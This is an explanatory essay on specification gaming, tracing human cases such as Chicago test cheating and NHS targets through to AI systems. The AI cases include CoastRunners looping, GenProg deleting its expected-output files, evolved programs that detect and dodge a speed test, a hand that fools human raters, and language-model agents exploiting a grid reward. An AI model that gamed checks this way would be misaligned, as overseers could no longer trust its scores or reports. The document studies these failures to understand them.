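B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much doing more of one task adds to the burden of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the amount of luck in the measure. In the example C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and C₁₂ is ½, so the numerator is 1 − 3 × ½ = −½ and the ideal bonus is negative. Since a teacher could easily lower scores on purpose to collect a negative bonus, the school does best to pay a salary with no bonus. A more accurate test would not change this, because luck appears only in the denominator.

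If reasoning were worth only 1 point an hour, the numerator would be +½ and a small bonus would help. If drilling the basics made reasoning easier to teach, C₁₂ would be negative and the bonus would increase the hours spent on both. With the sign of the last cost term reversed and a bonus of 3, the teacher spends 14 hours on tested skills and 12 on reasoning, and value minus cost rises from 40 to 44. In this model, whether a target backfires depends on whether the measured and unmeasured tasks compete for the worker's time, and on how much the unmeasured one matters.

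In the model's extreme case, it is best to pay no bonus at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder who can shift attention freely between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and working carefully, which the homeowner can't. If the job is worthless without care, a fixed price is best, because any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to stop taking care. They find the same pattern in fast food. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit, while franchisees of the same chain kept at least 90% of sales. A franchisee owns the business and will suffer if it runs down, so the chain can safely offer strong rewards for selling. The pattern fits the theory, but it could have other causes.

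### What Chicago's teachers did

Chicago's public schools provide some of the best evidence on how people respond to targets. In 1996 the district began to put schools on probation if too few of their pupils read at the national norm, and to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored too low. In "Rotten Apples" (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for teachers or administrators who had responded by changing pupils' answers or giving pupils the correct ones. They had each pupil's answer to every question on the annual tests for grades three to seven, over several years.

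Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating. Scores in a class that has cheated tend to jump sharply one year and be poor the next, because the pupils did not learn what the scores implied. Cheating also leaves traces on the answer sheets. A teacher in a hurry may correct the same run of questions for many pupils, leaving identical strings of answers, or pupils may miss easy questions and get hard ones right. Either sign can occur by chance or through good teaching, so they compared how often the two occurred together with how often that would happen if the signs were unrelated.

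They estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year. Cheating became more common after the stakes rose, particularly in low-achieving classrooms. In 2002 the district let them check their findings by retesting about 120 classrooms under supervision. Scores dropped sharply in the classrooms they suspected of cheating but hardly changed in those they had identified as having good teachers. The 4–5% is a minimum because the method would miss subtle cheating. Even if the true figure were double that, about nine in ten teachers would not have cheated, although it was easy to do.

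Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found a much more widespread response that broke no rules. Under the federal No Child Left Behind law of 2001, a school's rating depended on how many pupils reached a pass mark. Extra help could raise that number if it went to a pupil just below the mark, but not if it went to one far below or already above it. In "Left Behind by Design" (2010), Neal and Schanzenbach used earlier scores to sort Chicago fifth-graders by how likely they were to pass, then compared children tested just after the law came in with similar children tested just before. Scores rose noticeably in the middle of the range, but the weakest pupils, whom the law was meant to help, gained little or nothing. The district's own reforms of 1996 had produced the same pattern.

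This is the multitask model with pupils in place of tasks. The pupils in the middle probably did learn more, but which pupils benefited depended on how the target was set.

Firms lose money in similar ways. Ian Larkin, in "The Cost of High-Powered Incentives" (2014), studied a large software vendor whose commission rates rose steeply as a salesperson sold more within a quarter. Salespeople close to a higher rate offered customers bigger discounts to close deals before the quarter ended. Larkin estimated that this mispricing cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue. The scheme presumably survived because each deal was a real sale.

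### Eight minutes and four hours

From 2001 the English government rated hospitals and ambulance services with zero to three stars, published the results and threatened the managers of those that did badly. Critics called the regime "targets and terror". Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined its first years in a 2006 study of targets and gaming.

Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. According to official figures, some services managed only about 40% in 1999, but by 2003 even the worst was close to 70%. However, some services recorded a spike in response times just under eight minutes and very few just over it, a pattern that actual journey times would not produce. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" their times. Services also started the clock at different moments, and the share of calls they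 classed as life-threatening varied from under a tenth to over half.

Emergency departments had a target of dealing with patients within four hours. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit, because the four hours began only when patients came through the door. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. The official figure for patients seen within four hours reached 96%, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been seen in that time. Patients can misjudge how long they waited, but this is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

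The most serious harm that Bevan and Hood report came from a target for new appointments. Bristol Eye Hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits for existing patients, which had no target and were therefore an example of Holmstrom and Milgrom's unmeasured task. A senior doctor there told a parliamentary committee that at least 25 patients had lost vision over two years as a result.

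Bevan and Hood argued that nobody could tell how much of the improvement was real, because the government relied on figures supplied by the organisations it was judging and checked them too little.

### When targets did more good than harm

Carol Propper and colleagues, in "Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care" (2010), compared waiting times for planned operations in England and Scotland before and after England tightened its targets. Scotland had the same kind of health service and rising budgets, but did not threaten its managers as England did. Waits fell in England relative to Scotland. To look for the damage that the multitask model would predict, they also compared English hospitals under more and less pressure. They found no sign that the targets had drawn activity away from less closely monitored care or that patients left hospital in worse health.

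Such data can't rule out harm in a particular clinic, and harm did occur in Bristol. But a system-wide comparison is better evidence about the overall effect than a collection of bad cases, however well documented.

In "Saving Lives by Tying Hands" (2018), Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye found that departures from the emergency department bunched just before the four-hour limit. Doctors also admitted more people to hospital than they otherwise would have, partly to meet the limit. Yet the researchers estimated that the rule shortened the affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and cut their mortality by about 14%, apparently because sick people were treated sooner. The estimate depends on reconstructing what would have happened without the rule, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. A spike just before a limit shows that people are responding to the limit, but their response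 may still do more good than harm.

Schools in Texas produced both results under one system. David Deming and colleagues, in "School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment and Earnings" (2016), followed teenagers from the 1990s into adult life, so they could judge schools by students' later education and earnings, which no school could coach for. Texas rated high schools largely on pass rates, with one threshold for avoiding the label "Low-Performing" and a higher one for earning "Recognized". The researchers compared year groups within the same school that had faced different risks of missing a threshold.

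When a school risked the lowest rating, its pupils scored higher on the state exam. They were also more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and at 25 they earned about 1% more, so the higher scores reflected a lasting benefit. Pressure to reach the higher rating had no such benefit on average, and low-scoring pupils in those schools later got less education and earned markedly less. Schools trying to reach the higher rating had put more of these pupils into special education, where their scores did not count.

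The clearest case of a bonus that worked is at Safelite, a firm that replaces car windscreens, which switched its installers from hourly pay to pay per windscreen. Edward Lazear found in "Performance Pay and Productivity" (2000) that output per worker rose by 44%, about half of it because the same people worked faster and much of the rest because more productive people joined or stayed. Pay per windscreen could have encouraged rushed work, but a badly fitted windscreen soon breaks or leaks, and the company could trace it to the installer, who had to replace it without extra pay. This penalised installers for neglecting quality, the second task in the model, and quality did not suffer.

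The successes have much in common. Waiting for an operation is itself a harm to patients, so the target of shorter waiting times was close to its purpose. English hospitals and the weakest Texas schools also had plenty of room for real improvement, which made it feasible to meet their targets honestly. Problems arose in Texas where leaving pupils out of the count was easier than teaching them. These conditions don't guarantee that a given target will work, and an official setting one often won't know how easy the shortcut is until somebody takes it.

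### How the purpose drops out

Nobody in Bristol decided that established patients mattered less than new ones. Yudkowsky's November 2007 essay "Lost Purposes" is about how such a result can come about. He describes a student earnestly studying material that they don't find interesting and never intend to use. The student wants a well-paid job, which requires a degree, which requires an earlier degree, which requires a class in twelfth-century knitting patterns. Each step makes sense as a way to reach the next, but the student plans to forget everything after the exam.

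Someone who knows the whole plan can change a step that no longer serves its purpose. A person driving to a shop for milk turns round on hearing that the shop has closed. In an organisation, different people carry out the steps. Suppose a minister wants healthier patients and asks for shorter waits. The department turns this into a percentage, the hospital's chief executive turns that into a weekly figure for each clinic, and the clinic's manager asks a clerk to find slots for new patients. The clerk takes them from follow-up visits. If the clerk knows only the weekly figure, they can't tell from the job whether this helps make patients healthier.

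The American army's "body count" in Vietnam developed in a similar way. Commanders wanted to know how the war was going, and earlier estimates of enemy losses had been too high to believe. Counting only the bodies left on the battlefield was meant to be more cautious. Senior officers then began to judge units by the count and passed the pressure down, so units aimed to have bodies to report, in a war where it was often unclear who was a combatant. Campbell blamed this pressure for the massacre of civilians at My Lai, though that puts a lot of weight on one cause.

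Yudkowsky's essay argues from observations and presents no data. The Chicago and Bristol findings are consistent with its argument, but also with a simpler explanation, that everyone knew the purpose and the incentives outweighed it. The two explanations call for different responses. A clerk who has never been told what a figure is for might behave better once someone explains it, but an explanation probably won't change how a manager acts if he already knows the purpose and fears for his job.

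### What holds people back

The multitask model's conclusions would be much gloomier if people worked only for the bonus. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's version, a fixed salary is often best because teachers will teach some reasoning without a bonus for it. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a reply to Kerr, criticises later research for reducing reward systems to incentive pay and neglecting the other ways companies influence behaviour.

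A target can weaken shared norms. In "A Fine Is a Price" (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled at those centres and stayed high after the fine was abolished. Parents had apparently felt an obligation to the staff, and began to treat lateness as something they could buy. Payment may also weaken people's care for the work itself. In experiments by the psychologist Edward Deci in the early 1970s, students who had been paid to solve puzzles later spent less of their free time on them than unpaid students did. Psychologists and economists still dispute how general this effect is.

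Fear of exposure restrains even people who don't care about a target's purpose. A Chicago teacher who altered answer sheets risked dismissal and disgrace, and the risk grew with every colleague who might notice. But this fear does little to prevent less blatant gaming, such as giving extra help to pupils near the pass mark, because teachers don't lose their jobs for it.

The harm in Bristol became public because a doctor who worked there cared what the appointments were for and said so to Parliament. No such person worked alongside the robot arm that flipped its brick, and the arm had no reason to build the stack apart from the reward. A language model's training text at least includes what patients, inspectors and colleagues object to, though the model may not act on that knowledge.

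## Why does the cheapest route get found?

The reward alone doesn't explain why the robot arm flipped its brick, since stacking earned about as much. The usual explanation is that flipping was cheaper. The argument behind it has four premises:

1. Many different behaviours satisfy a specification, and the intended ones are only some of them.
2. Whatever selects the behaviour, whether training, a search program or a manager with a league table, responds to the score and not to the intention.
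3. Selection favours behaviours with higher scores.
4. Among behaviours with equal scores, selection keeps the one that costs least or that the search meets first.

The intended behaviour therefore results only if no shortcut scores higher, or scores as well with less effort. Nobody has to be lazy or dishonest for a shortcut to be taken.

Score and cost can also trade off. If S is the expected score of a behaviour and C is its cost in the same units, the shortcut wins when

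S(shortcut) − C(shortcut) > S(honest) − C(honest)

Suppose an honest route and a shortcut both earn 10 points, but the honest route takes effort worth 6 points and the shortcut takes effort worth 2. The shortcut then nets 8 points and the honest route nets 4. A designer could reverse this by awarding 5 extra points for honest work, but only if the scoring could distinguish it from the shortcut, in which case the shortcut would not have earned full marks.

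### Three meanings of "cheap"

Some ways of meeting a target take less effort than others. Copying homework, for example, saves a student an evening. Effort matters to people because they get tired, but it affects what a trained agent learns only if the reward includes a penalty for it or if the effort delays the reward, since the discount factor makes later rewards worth less.

An agent may also learn one behaviour rather than another because it is more likely to stumble on it. A learning agent can repeat only what it has already tried. Suppose random movement flips the brick once in 1,000 attempts and stacks it once in a million. After 10,000 attempts, the agent will have flipped the brick about ten times but will have only a 1% chance of having stacked it even once. Training then makes flips more common, which leaves fewer attempts in which a stack might occur.

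Finally, a behaviour can be easy to learn because the rule behind it is simple for a particular learner to represent. For many image classifiers, "grass means cow" is a simpler rule than any rule about a cow's shape.

The easiest route to find is often not the easiest to carry out. Raising rats for the Hanoi bounty was easy to think of but a lot of work. A one-line trick that makes a faulty program pass its tests may take a long search to find but almost no effort to use.

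### The boat race

The best-known case of a shortcut outscoring the intended route comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who were training agents on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but it gives points only for hitting targets along the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

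The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored higher than was possible by completing the course normally, and on average 20% higher than human players.

Some invented numbers show how a loop can beat a finish even when finishing pays well. Suppose the finish is worth 100 points and takes 100 steps to reach, while a target worth 10 points is available every 10 steps for ever. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at step n is worth 0.99ⁿ of its face value at the start, so

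finish: 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 36.6

loop: 10 × (0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99³⁰ + …) = 94.6

The loop becomes worth more than the finish after five hits, at step 50. The designer would have to raise the prize above 258 points to make finishing the better choice. Changing the discount factor would not help. As the agent becomes more patient, the value of the endless loop keeps growing, while the finish is never worth more than 100. A less patient agent discounts the distant finish more heavily than the nearby targets.

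The loop wins because it scores more than following the course, not because it takes less effort. It may well take more, since the circling boat has to steer continually and time its turns.

### Paying for progress without paying for circles

Designers often add small rewards for progress towards a goal, as Popov and colleagues did for the robot arm. This is called reward shaping, and it can create loops like the boat's. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

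Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. A bicycle moves along a line, losing 1 point for each move and gaining 100 when it reaches the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point on each round trip and scores highest by going back and forth without ever reaching the goal.

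Ng, Harada and Russell's solution is to give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to pay only for changes in it:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where F is the extra reward for a move, s and s′ are the situations before and after it, and γ is the discount factor. Klassen gives the bicycle's positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with no discounting. Each move forward still earns an extra 3 points, but each move back now loses 3. A round trip therefore costs 2 points, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

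This works because the extra rewards cancel. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, discounted by one step, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The Φ(s₁) terms cancel, as do the matching terms at every later step. Over a long enough run, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. (If the task ends, the potential at the end must be zero.) Every behaviour's total reward therefore changes by the same amount, so whichever was best before is still best.

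Klassen's proof shows that the same holds for each decision. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward for taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. With shaping, it becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The amount subtracted is the same for every action, so the actions' ranking does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other addition to the reward, apart from rescaling the whole reward, may change the best behaviour unless the designer knows more about the task.

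The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, but that reward may itself be wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat's targets as a shaping reward, whereas OpenAI describes them as the game's own score. If OpenAI is right, potential-based shaping could not have stopped the boat from circling, because circling was already the best way to earn the original reward.

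The theorem also concerns the best possible behaviour, and training may stop well short of that. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) uses a shaping reward, a bonus that encourages a language model to vary its answers without changing which policy is best. It warns that the model may still pursue the bonus at the expense of the task during training, so it caps the bonus and gives it only for correct answers. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tested the method on a running humanoid robot, reports that most successful robotics work has used simpler shaping without the guarantee.

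### What is simple for a neural network

Classifiers that learn from labelled examples can take shortcuts too. In a small demonstration from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Someone could sort these pictures by shape, by position, or, because the moons were smaller, by counting white pixels. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere. It had learned to use position, which worked as well as shape on the training pictures.

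Geirhos and colleagues also describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, the system could predict it fairly well without learning much about the disease.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution". Taken alone, this claim is untestable, because we could call whatever a network learned "easy". They recognise that ease needs explaining and trace it to the network's architecture, its training data, the error it minimises and the procedure that adjusts it. For example, a convolutional network could not have used the position shortcut, because it scans the whole image with the same small filters. But they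 do not offer a single measure of ease, and later researchers have not agreed on one. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several rival definitions of a simple feature. One counts a feature as simple if a basic readout can already detect it in the network before training, which at least lets researchers make a testable prediction.

A 2020 experiment by Harshay Shah and colleagues, which *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts, clearly showed neural networks' preference for simple features. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to give the right answer. The networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference. Using larger networks or several standard remedies did not change this. However, *Do We Always Need the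 Simplicity Bias?* (2025) shifted the preference on similar images just by changing the activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input. The preference therefore depends on how the network is built.

Researchers can also misidentify the shortcut. Standard networks labelled a cat with an elephant's skin texture an elephant, and Geirhos and colleagues took this as evidence that networks rely on texture and largely ignore shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting texture against shape, and found that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

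A more recent theory predicts when a learner will give up a simple shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training data as briefly as possible. The total length of a description is

L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples and D is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose a shortcut has L = 100 and D = 0.5, while the intended rule has L = 1,100 and D = 0.1. The totals are equal at 2,500 examples. With fewer examples the shortcut gives the shorter description, and with more the intended rule does.

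Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks. They report that networks changed the features they used in the order the theory predicted. They also found that a preference for simplicity can help. With limited data, the networks did not use the watermarks, because doing so meant memorising many separate patterns.

But more data helps only if the shortcut makes more mistakes than the intended rule. In the star and moon pictures, neither rule made any mistakes, so D was the same for both, and the network would learn the simpler one however many pictures it saw.

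### A searcher with no background

Yudkowsky's November 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines a selector that knows nothing about people. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you cannot go in. You have an "Outcome Pump", a device whose tiny time machine resets time unless the outcome you specified occurs. It does not understand language, so you identify your mother with a photograph and set the chance of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air, which moves her away from the centre as specified.

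Suppose you wish for your mother to be out of a burning building. You could forbid explosions as a way of getting her out, but she might then fall from a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky argues that the list of exceptions would never end, because each one covers only one of the judgements you would make about possible outcomes. You also care about whether she is burned, whether the rescue traumatises her and, to a lesser extent, whether the dog survives. He concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality.

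The pump is almost pure selection. It feels no effort and learns no rules, so the only sense in which an outcome can be cheap for it is that the outcome was likely anyway. The chance of a given future is proportional to

(its chance without the pump) × (the chance that the pump lets it stand)

This makes the explosion less inevitable than it seems in the story. Suppose that, without the pump, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a firefighter carries her out and a 1 in 100,000 chance of the explosion. If the pump is twice as likely to accept the explosion as the rescue, because the explosion throws her further, the rescue is still 50 times more likely. If it is 1,000 times as likely to accept the explosion, the explosion becomes ten times more likely than the rescue. Yudkowsky doesn't say how strongly the pump favours distance, but the story only works if it does so very strongly. The result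 therefore depends on optimisation pressure as well as on a bad specification.

One objection is that current AI systems are nothing like this. A language model has been trained on many accounts of rescues and can explain why nobody wants an explosion. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky replies that he never claimed an advanced AI would fail to understand human values. His point was about how much a system has to value, which is separate from what it can predict. This answers the charge that the essay has been refuted, but the objection still has some force. If a system can judge outcomes much as people do, designers can use its judgements in the specification instead of listing every exception themselves. A model that has learned from human behaviour will also tend to try ordinary solutions first.

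*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) provides some evidence on how much this background helps. Language models played a text version of a boat race on a small grid, where stepping onto arrow tiles earned reward and the aim was to complete laps. The prompt listed the available actions but not the aim. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an Alibaba model, went round the track. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, ended up stepping on and off a single tile, even after noting in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth.

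A version of Qwen3 without extended reasoning averaged −9 on the hidden measure of progress when it was not told the aim and 22 when it was, still below the 48 that the reasoning version averaged without being told. This suggests that a shared background can lead a model to the honest route, but that models with broadly similar backgrounds differ greatly in whether they take it.

### How well the premises hold

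The premise that many behaviours satisfy a specification fails when the rules fully define success, as they do in Go. It also matters less when designers add requirements. Krakovna and colleagues say a better specification for the brick would require its top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. This would rule out the flip, but designers can easily miss a requirement.

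Training, by design, selects systems only by their score. But people also choose which reward to use and which system to keep, and they can watch what the system does. Popov and colleagues changed their reward, and OpenAI noticed the circling boat. This slower selection removes obvious shortcuts much more reliably than ones that look like the intended behavior, so the gaming that remains after development is probably the hardest to see.

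Selection tends to favour higher scores, but a search can settle on the first rewarding behaviour it finds even when a better one is available. GPT-5-mini's loop averaged 9 points of visible reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24 by completing laps. Because the loop scored lower even on the stated measure, it is a mistake rather than gaming under Krakovna's stricter definition. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the reward in their grid tasks. They report that these models were competent enough to find a rewarding routine early and settled into it before discovering a safer one.

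The least secure premise is that the route requiring less effort wins when two routes score equally. The circling boat and the Hanoi rat farms show that gaming can be laborious, and the intricate exploits that Krakovna and colleagues expect from stronger algorithms may be laborious too. "The cheapest route wins" is therefore too strong as a general rule if "cheapest" means least effort. A shortcut wins when its advantage in score, ease of discovery or simplicity outweighs any extra work it takes. We have to measure these factors before we know which route won, or we could explain every result after the fact.

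### Two predictions

If the argument is right, gaming should become more common when honest work gets harder and the shortcut doesn't. In Chicago's schools, cheating increased most in low-achieving classrooms after the stakes rose, which fits this prediction, though those classrooms may have differed in other ways. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives a similar result for language models that get a large reward for a correct answer and a smaller one for a wrong answer in the right format. The model tends to exploit the format reward on problems it rarely solves but whose answers it can easily format.

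Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a well-formatted wrong answer gets 0.2. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts but formats its answer correctly nine times in ten, its average reward is about 0.18 per attempt, nearly all of it from formatting. Training then mostly teaches formatting. On a problem that the model solves eight times in ten, most of the reward comes from correct answers. A fair test of whether difficulty makes AI agents use loopholes more would make the task harder without changing the loophole, because a harder task may also have a weaker check or a shortcut that is harder to find.

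Gaming should also become less common as the shortcut gets harder or less rewarding. Safelite penalized careless work by making its installers redo it without pay. Such a change works only if it affects the process that selects the behavior. Making a shortcut tiring would deter a pupil but not a trained agent whose reward ignores effort. For the agent, the designer would have to make the shortcut score less, take longer or turn up less often during training.

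A small increase in a shortcut's cost may have no effect. In the example with two routes that both earn 10 points, raising the shortcut's cost from 2 to 5 still leaves it cheaper than the honest route, which costs 6. Even if the designer blocks that shortcut, gaming will stop only if every other shortcut costs more than 6.

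## What do the catalogues of gamed AI objectives show?

Stories of machines that gamed their objectives go back at least to the early 1980s, but for decades researchers mostly shared them in person. Several written collections have appeared since 2018. These collections are the best record of which parts of a specification tend to fail, but they are poor evidence of how often such failures happen.

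### From word of mouth to a spreadsheet

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, gathered cases from digital evolution, a field in which a computer copies a population of candidate solutions with random changes, scores each with a formula called a fitness function, and lets the high scorers leave more copies. The organisers asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published 32, all first-hand. Only some of these are specification gaming, while others are legitimate solutions that surprised people, or parallels with biology.

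Krakovna published the master list in April 2018, merging several earlier lists and inviting readers to send in more examples. It began with 30. Krakovna and colleagues counted about 60 in their DeepMind post two years later, and a copy saved in 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62. In the newest example, from 2021, a simulated runner rewarded for forward speed ended up spinning and setting off an overflow error in the physics engine. The oldest examples involve Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s. It won a naval war game two years running, at one point by spending its whole budget on a huge number of immobile, defenceless ships. It also collected credit inside its own system by falsely listing itself as the author of valuable items.

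In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues published a sequel to the evolution collection, with 26 cases from several branches of machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. Adding the three totals would count many cases twice, because at least 14 of the 62 entries on Krakovna's list came from Lehman and colleagues, and at least six of the cases in the sequel were already on the list.

### Measures that leave something out

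Many of the cases involve a measure that captures only part of the goal. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but also some motionless towers whose centre of gravity was already high. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now did nearly ten times better, but when he watched them, he saw long poles with a few large blocks on top. Each one kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air as it somersaulted. The new measure no longer rewarded standing still, but a creature could still score well without jumping.

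GenProg repairs faulty software by breeding altered versions of a program and favouring those that pass more tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the researchers scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct output, stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, which left nothing to compare against, so every program in the population received full marks.

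The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in which a separate learning agent controls each unit of an army. Its designers rewarded the agents for damaging an enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units have shields that grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, recalls that the agents learned to leave these units alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again, in a loop like the circling boat's.

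### Judges that a behaviour can fool

If a person judges the result, a behaviour only has to look right to that person. The simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object comes from a 2017 project in which people compared pairs of video clips, as they did for the backflip. The rater saw the scene from a single camera, so clips of the hand hovering looked like success, and training made hovering more common. The team then added visual cues that helped raters judge depth.

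This is one of the field's best-known stories, but it is thinly documented. Krakovna and colleagues credit it to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). That paper's instructions to raters cover simulated robots that hop, walk, swim and reach, but no grasping task. The story comes from the team's blog post, and the passage that Dharna and colleagues reproduce from it describes the hand in a sentence or two, without giving the number of training runs that ended this way. The hand didn't need any concept of an evaluator to "trick the evaluators", as the post puts it, because random movement only had to bring it to a position that raters liked.

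A reward model can make the same kind of mistake as a person. In an experiment with the Atari game Hero, one gave credit for shots that seemed about to hit a spider, and the agent learned to fire shots that barely missed.

Charles Ofria was studying programs that copy themselves and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. After every mutation, he paused the system, used an automatic test to measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate environment, and deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

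Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. Programs evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and those that passed copied faster outside it. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

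### Faults in the simulated world

A reasonable measure can still be gamed if the simulator has a flaw. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot, from a 2019 video by the YouTube programmer Code Bullet, that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The physics engine let one leg overlap the other, which produced a force that pushed the robot along.

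In 1997 Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to produce control programs for the brakes that stop an aircraft when it lands on a carrier and hooks a cable. A good program would stop the plane quickly without straining the plane, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. The programs were applying a force too large for the computer to store as a number. The stored value rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded the landing as perfectly gentle when it would have torn the plane apart.

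OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents exploited several faults in their simulated environment. In an early version, the playing area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it for ever. The researchers enclosed the area and penalised agents for leaving it. Later, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to get rid of the ramps the seekers climbed by pushing them into a corner at an angle that sent them through the wall.

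### Worlds that a network has learned

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next in an environment, so that an agent can practise in the predicted environment. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one on the shooting game Doom and then trained a small controller entirely within it. In some runs the controller's movements had effects that are impossible in the real game. They kept the monsters from ever shooting a fireball, and when one did start to form, they made it vanish.

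The controller could read the model's internal state as well as the picture a player would see, which helped it find movements that caused wrong predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such a policy will usually fail in the real game, because it scores well by reaching situations unlike any the model learned from. Krakovna's list has a related case from 2017, in which planning programs chose routes through the parts of the environment that their model predicted worst. Programmers can find and fix a simulator bug in the code, but a learned model is likely to be wrong wherever it has little data, and an agent that searches for high predicted reward will tend to end up there.

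### How good is the evidence?

The catalogues are good evidence that gaming does not depend on one kind of algorithm. Eurisko followed hand-written rules of thumb, Krcah's creatures evolved, and the hide-and-seek agents learned by reinforcement. These methods have little in common except that they all keep behaviour that scores well, which supports the premise that selection depends on the score and not on the designer's intention.

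The catalogues can't show how common gaming is, because nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. Sixty-two cases could have come from a few hundred experiments or from a million. The lists are surely incomplete, since Lehman and colleagues explain that journals expect a paper to report the final, successful experiment, so many cases are never published. People are also more likely to remember and submit funny cases, such as a somersaulting pole, than dull ones, such as a slightly inflated score. Lehman and colleagues suggested surveying researchers about how often their systems surprise them, which would at least give a denominator for estimating how common such cases are.

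The lists probably also overrepresent gaming that is easy to see. In another StarCraft experiment, rewards were rising and the researchers thought their agents were learning to fight, until they watched them. The agents were running out of the area in which the learning program controlled them, so the game's own, fairly competent AI took over and won the battle. If the agents had stayed in that area and gamed the reward in a less visible way, the case might never have reached a catalogue.

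Some entries are not clearly gaming. In 2019 a programming error reversed the sign of a language model's reward and of a penalty meant to keep its text natural, and the model learned to write fluent obscenities. The model found no loophole, since it was being rewarded for the opposite of what people wanted. Another entry, about a key that reappears in the game Montezuma's Revenge, includes a note that the game's makers may have intended this. The sources for other entries are a tweet, a forum comment or a video.

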